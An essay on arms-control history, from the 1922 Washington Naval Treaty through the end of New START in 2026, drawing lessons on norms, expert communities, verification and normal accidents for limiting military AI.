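# Lessons for AI from the history of arms control, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the nuclear treaties

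## The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and why it lasted only until 1936

Rival states have tried several times to end arms races by agreement. Writers on AI policy now study those attempts to judge whether the United States and China could agree to limit advanced AI. The history can help them only if the agreements slowed the races and whatever made them work has some counterpart in AI. An arms race here means two or more rival states building up weapons in response to each other. Arms control means agreed limits between rivals on the number, type, testing or use of weapons. Verification is how each party checks that the others keep the agreement.

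The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It limited capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of naval power, and it lapsed at the end of 1936. In his encyclopedia entry *Washington Naval Arms Limitation Treaty*, Robert Gordon Kaufman calls the conference that produced the treaty the most ambitious American effort to limit arms before the nuclear treaties.

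An earlier naval race, between Britain and Germany, had ended without any agreed limit. From 1898 Germany was building a battle fleet, aiming for two thirds of Britain's strength in capital ships, and by 1909 Britain was openly building to counter it. Richard Haldane, the British secretary of war, went to Berlin in February 1912 to seek a deal. A month later Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, proposed a "naval holiday" in which Britain would drop five capital ships if Germany dropped the three it planned for 1913. He repeated the proposal twice in 1913, but it never led to an agreement. Dirk Bönker, in 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), blames both sides' refusal to sign anything to their disadvantage, and the veto that Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, held over any compromise. The naval historian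 John H. Maurer (2014) adds that the German government wanted a political understanding with Britain before any ship limits. Britain eventually won the race by outspending Germany. In 1914 it had 45 modern capital ships in service or under construction, and Germany had 26. Bönker does not think the race caused the decision for war, though it left a mistrust that made diplomacy harder.

### Why three governments wanted to stop in 1921

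After the First World War, the winners began a new naval arms race. An American programme of 1916 called for 16 capital ships, and the yards had finished one of them by late 1921. The Japanese navy wanted eight new battleships and eight new battlecruisers to match them, and Britain had four very large ships on order.

Britain, Japan and the United States could not easily pay for their naval programmes. According to Maurer's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* in The National Interest, British output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921, and Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, almost a third of all national spending, while its economy shrank by more than 8 percent. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister behind Japan's programme, admitted that he was at his wit's end. Even Britain's conservative newspapers, which normally supported the navy,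 campaigned against spending on battleships. In the United States, Congress overwhelmingly passed Senator William Borah's resolution asking the president to call a conference with Britain and Japan. President Warren Harding, who had campaigned for a big navy, sent the invitations.

Harding was still prepared to build the ships. A month before the conference, he told a friendly journalist that if the others refused to agree, the United States would "go to it". The British and Japanese took the threat seriously. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes the British chancellor, Austen Chamberlain, expecting the Americans to outstrip Britain in any race, and Katō saying that Japan was "simply not up to it". The offer therefore came from the country best able to win a race, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that only equals reach agreements.

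### What Hughes offered and what the treaty limited

Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, opened the negotiations on November 12, 1921 with a list of ships to scrap, surprising delegates who had expected a speech of welcome. His plan, printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), measured each navy's strength by the tonnage of its capital ships and based each country's allowance on its existing strength. The United States would scrap 15 new ships, on which it had already spent over $330 million, and 15 old ones. Together, the American, British and Japanese navies would scrap almost 1.88 million tons. Hughes argued that no naval power could be expected to make such sacrifices alone.

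The final agreement was close to the offer. The table compares the two in tons. The figures for what each country finally gave up come from Michael Krepon's post *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012).

| | United States | British Empire | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships to scrap or abandon, Hughes's offer | 845,740 | 583,375 | 448,928 |
| Capital ships given up in the end | 771,000 | 591,000 | 415,000 |
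| Treaty ceiling on capital ships | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 |
| Treaty ceiling on aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 |
| Ceiling on cruisers and destroyers, offered but not in the treaty | 450,000 | 450,000 | 270,000 |
| Ceiling on submarines, offered but not in the treaty | 90,000 | 90,000 | 54,000 |

The treaty limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan to 315,000, giving the famous ratio of 5:5:3. The carrier ceilings follow the same proportion. France and Italy received 175,000 tons each, or 1.67 on this scale. The 1.75 in most accounts fits Hughes's first plan, which The Spectator (1921) reported at the time and which set lower ceilings of 500,000 and 300,000 tons. The plan changed partly because Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu*, and the United States then completed two more battleships of its own (as the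 U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes* recorded) to preserve the ratio.

The ceilings applied to replacement tonnage, the level at which the fleets would settle as old ships wore out. Until then, the United States could keep 525,850 tons, Britain 558,950 and Japan 301,320, once the Americans and British had finished the few new ships the treaty still allowed them. Japan therefore started at about 57 percent of the American figure.

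The rest of the text, in *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States*, under the heading *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), filled in the rules:

- No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches in calibre.
- No country could start a new capital ship for ten years from November 12, 1921. The exceptions were two British ships and some French and Italian replacements.
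- A surplus ship had to lose its guns, ammunition and fire-control gear within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Within eighteen months its owner had to sink it, break it up or turn it into a target.
- The United States, Britain and Japan would build no new fortifications or naval bases on specified Pacific islands, and would not enlarge the existing ones.

The treaty did not limit naval aircraft. The original American proposal had already excluded them, on the grounds that commercial aircraft could be adapted for military use too easily for a limit to be practicable.

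### Why Japan could accept 60 percent

Japanese naval planners had demanded 70 percent of American strength, and American planners would not go above 60 percent. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the maximum size. Katō accepted the lower figure and asked for the freeze on fortifications in exchange.

The trade made military sense for him because a fleet gets weaker the farther it sails from its bases. The freeze covered Guam and the Philippines, though not Hawaii, so an American fleet that crossed the Pacific to fight Japan would arrive without a major base for repairs. It would also have to leave ships behind if there was any danger in the Atlantic. The historian Arthur Tiedemann, whom Krepon quotes, concluded that the ratio made a Japanese attack on the eastern Pacific unlikely to succeed, while the freeze gave Japan unchallengeable control of East Asian waters.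 Hughes gave up little, since he believed (rightly, in Maurer's view) that Congress would never pay for big bases in Guam or the Philippines in peacetime.

Hughes also knew how far Japan would compromise, because Herbert Yardley's Cipher Bureau, a small codebreaking office that the State Department and the army jointly funded, had solved the Japanese diplomatic cipher. According to a U.S. Army history, Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages and learned the lowest ratio that the Japanese government would accept. That probably helped Hughes hold out for 60 percent, but it is doubtful that it made the treaty possible. The NSA, the U.S. signals intelligence agency, judges the bureau's intelligence to have been of "mixed importance" at the conference. The Japanese navy also had its own reasons to settle. *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington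 Naval Conference* (Costlow, 2022) quotes the navy's reply to Katō during the talks, in which it called 70 percent mandatory but conceded that a lower ratio was unavoidable, because a breakdown would bring a building race that Japan could not win.

### Checking without inspectors

The treaty had no inspectors and no body to hear complaints. Each country had to tell the others when it authorised a replacement capital ship or carrier, when it laid the keel and when it completed the ship, along with the ship's displacement and main dimensions. Common definitions made the reports comparable. "Standard displacement", for example, meant the weight of a ship ready for sea with its crew and ammunition but without fuel.

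This was enough for the main limits because, as Robert Farley puts it in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, battleships are "easy to define and hard to hide". A battleship takes years to build in a large shipyard and has to go to sea to be used, so anyone could count them.

Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine officer who taught history at the US Naval Academy, found that Japan understated the displacement of new cruisers by as much as 3,000 tons, against a limit of 10,000. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were also each about 3,000 tons too heavy. Hoffman sees no sign that any of this affected the outcome of later battles. Checking from outside could catch an extra ship, but it was much less reliable for judging how heavy or well armed a ship was. When Japan built the giant *Yamato* class after the limits had lapsed, it concealed the ships' firepower and armour from American and British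 intelligence.

### Cruisers, London and the end of the limits

The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number. Hughes's offer had included ceilings on cruisers and submarines, but the final text omitted them. All three navies could therefore build as many of the largest permitted cruisers as they could afford. The historian Sadao Asada, in a passage that Costlow cites, describes Japan's heavy cruisers as intended substitutes for battleships. By 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States.

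Some of the effort went into carriers. The navies had hardly begun to fill their carrier allowances, and the treaty let them convert hulls that they would otherwise have had to scrap, such as the battlecruisers that became *Lexington* and *Saratoga*. Somogyi and Blanton point out in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022) that these clauses did much to encourage the type of ship that later displaced the battleship. Hoffman counts this as a benefit, since all three navies would have spent the money on battleships without the treaty.

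A conference at Geneva in 1927 tried and failed to limit total cruiser tonnage, which the Washington treaty had left open. France and Italy refused to take part, and the United States, Britain and Japan could not agree on how to divide the tonnage. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan 60 percent of American strength in heavy cruisers, 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers, and equality in submarines. It also extended the pause in building capital ships to 1936. In 1930 and 1931, Japanese naval construction fell to its lowest level since the First World War, under a liberal government that wanted to comply and to save money. But the new ceilings mostly fixed fleets at their existing size, and the ratios for smaller ships bound only the United States, Britain and Japan.

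The Japanese government that wanted to comply did not last. Many Japanese officers had seen the ratio as a humiliation from the start, and the Depression and the army's seizure of Manchuria in 1931 strengthened their position. According to Maurer and Maurer, they had also come to believe that American industrial potential mattered little if American politicians lacked the will to use it. This belief removed the fear that had led Katō to negotiate. Takahashi Korekiyo, who had welcomed the 1922 settlement as prime minister, continued to resist naval spending as finance minister until rebel soldiers murdered him in February 1936.

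The treaty was to remain in force until at least December 31, 1936, and any signatory could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, so the treaty ended on the earliest date allowed. At a second London conference in 1935 and 1936, the Japanese delegates demanded full parity, did not get it, and left. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty without them. In 1938 the Japanese government declined to give assurances about the size of its new battleships, and what was left of the system collapsed.

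### What historians make of it

The lessons people draw from the treaty have changed over time. In his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), Ernest May recalls that commentators praised Hughes's boldness in the 1920s but saw wishful thinking in the 1930s. Early in the Cold War, opponents of international control of nuclear weapons cited the treaty as proof that an agreement needs strict enforcement. In 1973 the political scientist Hedley Bull used it to warn that limits on one weapon stimulate work on others.

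On the favourable reading, the treaty stopped a real arms race for over a decade. Half of the 30 American ships that Hughes offered to scrap were still under construction, some more than 60 percent complete. Japan finished no new battleship during the 15-year building holiday. Emily Goldman, whose 1994 book Kaufman cites for this view, considers the Washington treaties essential in averting hostility between Britain and the United States. Hoffman argues that in the Pacific the limits held back Japan more than any other power. In 1936 Japan had used its full carrier allowance, while the United States was more than 50,000 tons below its own.

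Costlow, a former Pentagon official, thinks the same events reflect a political calm. By 1919 the British government was already budgeting on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Congress was cutting the navy before the Washington conference began, and when Katō heard of the invitation, he said that there had never been a chance of building his full fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan. In Costlow's view, the treaty confirmed these decisions and then did harm, because Congress was reluctant to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish. Kaufman's own 1990 book is also on this side. He summarises it as arguing that American restraint tempted the Japanese navy into an unrestrained race.

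Costlow is right that all three governments wanted to end the naval race, but this does not show that any of them would have stopped alone. Harding was ready to ask Congress for the ships if the talks failed, and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, disliked the cost of a race and the thought of American supremacy about equally. The treaty gave each government assurance that the others would stop too. It is harder to say how much building the treaty prevented. Hoffman's evidence that Congress would not fund even the ships the treaty allowed is a good answer to the charge that the treaty disarmed the United States, but it also suggests that the American programme might have dwindled without any treaty.

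The same evidence weakens the case that the limits caused American unreadiness in 1941. Henry Stimson, who led the American delegation to London in 1930 and was secretary of war a decade later, blamed Congress, the president and the public. In 1936 the navy's building plans did not aim to reach even treaty strength until 1942. With the fleet that far below the limits, they could have held back building only by encouraging the hope of further cuts that Costlow describes.

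The 1930s are less disputed. Kaufman reports general agreement that naval limits made sense while the three powers were on good terms, and became unrealistic once Japan set out to dominate China. Japan gave two years' notice of its withdrawal, which gave the others time to rearm, but Krepon notes that the United States still reacted slowly.

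## Nuclear treaties from 1946 to 2026 and what they achieved

The first American plan to control nuclear weapons included inspections and penalties, which the naval treaty had lacked. On June 14, 1946, Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States on the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect the rest. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no Security Council veto could block the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the controls were working.

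Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed reversing the American sequence, so that countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks within three months, and discuss controls afterwards. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own programme while only the United States had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its monopoly in return for a promise that nobody could check. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. Better drafting would probably not have saved it, because Stalin had already ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in August 1949.

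### The hotline and the dispute over three inspections or seven

Over the next sixteen years the two governments agreed on very little about weapons, apart from keeping them out of Antarctica. The Cuban Missile Crisis, a thirteen-day confrontation over Soviet missiles in Cuba, followed in October 1962. American officials took about twelve hours to receive and decode one of the messages in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered a settlement. In June 1963 the two sides agreed to set up a direct teletype line, known as the hotline. It was a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. It needed no verification because each side could tell whether the line worked.

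A ban on nuclear tests was much harder to check. Explosions in the open air spread debris that aircraft and ground stations could detect from far away. For underground explosions, governments relied on seismology. This could not always distinguish a test from an earthquake (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The United States therefore wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviet government worried that the inspectors would be spies.

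The two sides argued for three years over the number of visits. In 1960 the Soviet delegation offered three a year and the Americans wanted 20. Moscow withdrew its offer in 1961. By late 1962 the Americans had come down to between eight and ten, partly because their instruments had improved. In December Khrushchev wrote to President John F. Kennedy accepting two or three, believing that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said this would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned only eight to ten. Washington then came down to seven, but Moscow stayed at three. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his ministers to accept three and looked foolish when the Americans asked for more.

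Seven visits would have caught more cheating than three, but neither number would have made cheating impossible. Suppose that a country had 70 ambiguous tremors in a year (an invented figure) and that five were secret tests. Inspectors who chose at random would catch at least one test about 42 percent of the time with seven visits and 20 percent with three. They would do better by choosing the most suspicious tremors. The chance of detection that each government would accept depended on how much it feared a secret test, which is why Daley treats both numbers as political judgments about tolerable uncertainty. The negotiators also disagreed about inspection procedures, so a compromise on five visits might not have settled the matter.

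The negotiators eventually gave up on banning underground tests, which would have required inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned only explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and each country used its own sensors to check the others. The treaty did a lot for public health, although France and China did not sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow the development of weapons; the United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

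Monitoring has since improved a great deal. A 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions has a planned network of 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and about 90 percent of them are running, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). The treaty is still not in force. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

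### Inspections for countries without the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited who could have nuclear weapons. It recognised the five states that had tested one before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promised not to acquire the weapons. In exchange they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the arms race.

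The checks fall almost entirely on the states without weapons. These states must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, and let its inspectors confirm that none of it goes into bombs. For two decades, routine inspections covered only the sites that a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme that the annual visits had almost entirely missed. This failure led the agency to draw up an Additional Protocol in 1997, which gives inspectors wider access. Each country had to agree to the protocol separately, and by the end of 2024 it was in force in 143 countries, according to the Congressional Research Service.

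### Counting launchers while the warheads multiplied

The superpowers did not limit their own arsenals until 1972, by which time they had roughly equal strategic forces. The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and well over a thousand by 1970.

The bargaining began with missile defences. The United States and the Soviet Union first discussed the link between attack and defence at a meeting in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, according to a post by Michael Krepon included in Arms Control Wonk's *How arms control was invented*. The Americans argued that if one side built a defence, the other would add enough missiles to overwhelm it, leaving both poorer and no safer. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, could not see why anyone would want to limit a weapon that saved lives, but his government later accepted the American argument.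 The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each side two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site.

SALT I, signed the same day, froze the number of missile launchers (silos on land and launch tubes on submarines) for five years. The United States kept 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union about 1,600, but the United States had more bombers and warheads, which the agreement did not limit. Each side counted the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide launchers from them.

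The agreement limited launchers, but one launcher could carry several warheads. Both countries were developing missiles with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let a single missile strike several targets. Between 1970 and 1975, the US Air Force replaced 550 single-warhead Minuteman missiles with three-warhead Minuteman IIIs. This added 1,100 warheads without adding launchers, so it did not break the agreement. From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union did the same with larger missiles, some of which could carry ten warheads.

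SALT I counted launchers largely because satellites could see them, but it did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. The naval powers had counted battleships for much the same reason, and their navies had put their effort into cruisers instead. The more serious problem with SALT I was that one incoming missile with multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs) can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos, so a government that expects an attack is under pressure to launch first (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated SALT I, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

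### Inspectors at the missile bases

Counting warheads meant letting foreign officers look inside the missiles, which the Soviet Union refused to allow until Mikhail Gorbachev changed the policy in the 1980s. The table lists the main treaties that followed.

| Treaty | Limit | On-site checks | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with a range of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections for 13 years, with resident inspectors outside one missile plant in each country | United States withdrew in 2019 |
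| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers on each side | Many kinds of inspection, plus exchange of data from missile flight tests | Expired in 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads on each side | None of its own | New START replaced it in 2011 |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all, on each side | Up to 18 inspections a year, plus data exchanges twice a year | Expired in February 2026 |

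Under the INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, more than two thirds of them Soviet. START I counted each missile of a given type as carrying a set number of warheads, and inspectors could check that a missile did not carry more. New START let inspectors choose a missile at a base and count the warheads actually on it.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it could carry. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated estimate, also includes the weapons stored at bomber bases. It puts deployed strategic warheads at 1,670 for the United States and 1,796 for Russia at the start of 2026. Both figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they don't imply a violation because the treaty counted bomber weapons differently.

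### The end of New START

Verification under New START broke down years before the treaty expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation. It refused inspections and data exchanges but said it would still respect the limits. The United States then withheld its own data. The treaty allowed only one extension, of five years, and Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin had used it in 2021. In September 2025, according to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty* (2026), Putin proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for one more year. President Donald Trump turned this down, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026.

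The US government wanted a new agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the US and Russia talked. Exactly six months after New START expired, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington was refusing dialogue under current conditions. At the end of September, the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

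Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on November 19. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and repeated that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Their statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China has long refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller, but in his remarks at the summit Xi left out the usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first. Trump said that morning that China had asked whether he would cut 2,000 American warheads if it halted its build-up. Daryl Kimball, the association's director, wrote in *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that in early December the United States was still not negotiating limits with Russia or China.

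It is too early to tell how much New START was limiting the American and Russian arsenals. New missiles are arriving slowly. Kristensen and Korda put the new American land-based missile at least four years behind schedule and Russia's Sarmat more than eight. Loading stored warheads onto existing missiles would be a faster way to expand. The United States has about 1,930 warheads in reserve, and Russia has about 810 long-range warheads in reserve. The treaty's expiry also ended the official data on deployments, so outsiders would find it harder to notice such a change.

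### Whether the treaties caused the restraint

The world had about 70,300 nuclear warheads at the 1986 peak and about 12,187 at the start of 2026, a fall of 83 percent. Officials often credit arms control agreements for the fall, but Kristensen and colleagues object that by far the largest part of it came in the 1990s, and that the total is still shrinking only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number of warheads available for military use rose by about 130 during 2025.

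In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued against arms control in general. He thought that rivals who might go to war need limits but distrust each other too much to agree on them, and that by the time they can agree, they no longer need them. Much of the nuclear record fits this view. The American stockpile peaked in 1967 and had fallen by about a quarter by 1986, before any treaty required a cut. In the autumn of 1991, Presidents George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range weapons, without a treaty or verification. A decade later, George W. Bush intended to cut long-range forces unilaterally, and put the cuts into the Moscow Treaty only because Russia insisted. The Congressional Research Service, which is not hostile to arms control, says that Cold War agreements "rarely forced" either side to change its planned forces much.

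But bitter rivals did reach agreements. President Richard Nixon signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks after ordering the mining of North Vietnamese ports that Soviet supply ships used. Soviet troops were still fighting in Afghanistan when Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty. Gray is wrong if he means that enemies cannot agree at all. He has a stronger case about the size of the cuts, since most agreements made at tense moments froze forces or banned things that neither side badly wanted.

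The INF Treaty is the main exception, and the best evidence that a treaty changed what was built. It removed missiles that both sides had recently deployed at great expense. Since it ended, Russia has used the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile that the treaty would have banned, against Ukraine and deployed it in Belarus. But the US government accused Russia of breaking the treaty years before the United States left it, so the limits had probably weakened already. The ABM Treaty's effect is less certain. It may have prevented a costly race between defences and the missiles needed to overwhelm them, but Congress had doubts about missile defence anyway, and the United States shut its only permitted site in 1976.

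China is a rough comparison, because no treaty has ever capped its arsenal. It kept a small one for decades, which shows that a country can hold back without a treaty, but its leaders could change that policy without giving anyone notice. China now has about 620 warheads and, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate, more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

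The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a stronger claim to success. In March 1963 Kennedy said he feared that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. There are nine today. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the weapons that the Soviet Union had left on their territory. But Kennedy gave those numbers while arguing for a test ban, so comparing them with today's count is generous to the treaty. American alliances also gave countries such as West Germany and Japan less reason to build a bomb, and American pressure helped stop programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The treaty probably made it easier for countries to go without the bomb, since inspections let a government see that its neighbours were not building one either. Nobody knows how much of the gap between 20 and nine is due to the treaty.

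Some scholars think that none of this would have begun without the Cuban Missile Crisis. The timing supports them, because the hotline and the test ban both came within a year of the crisis. Kennedy also named a test ban as a priority in his letter of October 28, 1962, which welcomed Khrushchev's decision to withdraw the missiles. Fear seems to have mattered again in the 1980s. Krepon writes that President Ronald Reagan turned from confrontation to reassurance in late 1983, when alarm was high in Moscow and well before Gorbachev came to power.

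The test ban talks had begun in 1958, four years before the Cuban missile crisis, and Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections repeated what his delegation had proposed in 1960. The crisis made the Soviet Union build nuclear weapons faster. Its deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American official afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to them again. The build-up gave the Soviet Union the parity that SALT I depended on, because a Soviet government that was far behind would have had to agree to stay behind if it accepted a ceiling on missiles. The test ban had not required parity, and in 1963 the United States still had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union.

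## What Maas and others concluded for military AI

Matthijs Maas drew three conclusions from the history of nuclear arms control in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019). Norms can slow the spread of a weapon once states have built them into institutions. Organised communities of experts can bring arms control about. Many military AI systems will remain prone to accidents however well people run them, so promises of human control are largely inadequate. Maas had already argued for norms and expert communities in a 2018 paper, which responded to the common assumptions that AI arms races are inevitable and that governments ignore calls for restraint that conflict with their interests.

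These conclusions concern weapons and military decisions, not AI as a whole. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear record. She found that scholars, including Maas, tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for the general competition in AI, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy. Maas's narrower question is also easier, because a government can give up a weapon without giving up the underlying technology.

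### Norms and the nine nuclear powers

A norm is a shared expectation about how a responsible state behaves. Kennedy feared there would be 15 or 20 nuclear powers, but nine exist, and that gap is the main evidence that norms slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* uses the same history to argue against the common belief that powerful technologies always spread widely.

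The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Maas cites, gave more direct evidence for norms in 1996 by comparing France with Ukraine. When France tested a bomb in 1960, its leaders treated the test as proof that France was still a great power. Ukraine had security reasons to keep its Soviet warheads in the 1990s, but by then most of the world had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and keeping them would have associated Ukraine with North Korea rather than France. Maas also cites a 2016 statistical study by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, which found that countries in the treaty were less likely to pursue a bomb, even after allowing for the fact that countries with little interest in one were more likely to join.

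This suggests that military usefulness alone does not determine who acquires AI weapons. If governments came to see it as disreputable to have weapons that choose and attack targets without human approval, some would forgo them. A treaty would then set up regular meetings and appoint officials whose job is to defend that attitude.

A nuclear bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, whereas anyone can copy software at almost no cost. Eoin McNamara (2024) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* that the nuclear taboo was only one of several safeguards against proliferation, along with the difficulty of building the weapon. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* goes further, arguing that comparing a general-purpose technology with the bomb risks raising false hopes of controlling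 how far AI models spread. This is a good argument against trying to stop AI from spreading, but a weaker one against a norm on a single military use. Any country with a chemical industry can make poison gas, yet the ban on chemical weapons has mostly held.

The norm argument is weaker on the question of who would have to hold back. The Non-Proliferation Treaty suited both superpowers because it mainly restricted other countries. A norm against autonomous weapons would have to bind the leading military powers themselves. Governments have discussed these weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's latest book, Simon Chesterman (2026) observes that the countries most able to deploy them have tended to be the least willing to accept even non-binding commitments. He adds that many governments have quietly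 tolerated Ukraine's use of such weapons out of sympathy for its defence against Russia.

### What experts did for the ABM Treaty

In political science, an epistemic community is a network of experts who share knowledge and aims and who influence policy. For a nuclear example, Maas cites a 1992 article by Emanuel Adler. In the late 1950s, American strategists and scientists at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT developed the theory that each superpower is safer if the other's missiles can survive a first strike, because then neither has a reason to attack first. Missile defences upset that balance. Some of these experts joined the Kennedy administration. Others put the argument to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, where researchers from both blocs had met since 1957. Soviet specialists had therefore been hearing the idea for some years before their government accepted it in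 the ABM Treaty.

Adler explains where the idea came from better than why both governments acted on it. The American experts' proposals already suited many politicians in Congress. Experts without that advantage did badly. Before the bomb existed, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to get colleagues to keep fission research secret, with at best limited success, as Hatz's review describes. Niels Bohr's wartime appeals to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control also failed.

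AI weapons have had an expert community since about 2009, when academics founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. As Chesterman recounts, larger campaign groups took up the subject, a UN rapporteur called for a moratorium in 2013, and a group of government experts has met every year since 2017. The talks have not produced a treaty and have stalled, partly over how to define a lethal autonomous weapon and "meaningful human control", the requirement that people, not software, make the important decisions about using force. The experts got autonomous weapons onto the agenda within a few years, which is an achievement, but well short of what Adler credits to the strategists of the 1960s.

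Governments employed most of the nuclear scientists, whereas many leading AI experts work for companies. McNamara worries that large financial interests might compromise some of them. He credits experts' criticism with helping to move the Biden administration from voluntary guidelines to an order with binding safety rules in October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Working for a company can also give experts leverage that the Pugwash scientists lacked. In early 2026 the AI company Anthropic clashed publicly with the US Department of Defense after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the department not to use the Claude model for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance.

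Fujimoto and Benz (2026), two researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, make the most recent version of the expert argument in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that diplomats cannot limit military AI alone, because nobody yet knows how to check such a limit. Inspectors under the INF Treaty measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement exists for AI systems, and research into the inner workings of neural networks does not yet give evidence that all experts would accept as conclusive. Fujimoto and Benz therefore want AI researchers to take a leading role in developing tools for checking limits. They concede that it may be too early for limits, and point to confidence-building measures as another way to reduce risk.

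Fujimoto and Benz are right that someone has to invent an equivalent of the neutron detector for AI. But the inspectors could use their detector only because Gorbachev had agreed to let them in, and research could not have replaced his consent. Fujimoto and Benz are also too confident when they write that nuclear agreements "demonstrably" made war less likely.

### Normal accidents and human control

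The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" in a 1984 book that grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station. A normal accident is a failure that should be expected in any complex, tightly coupled system, however well people run it. In a complex system, the parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a fault spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safeguards may not help, since each adds parts that can fail or interact.

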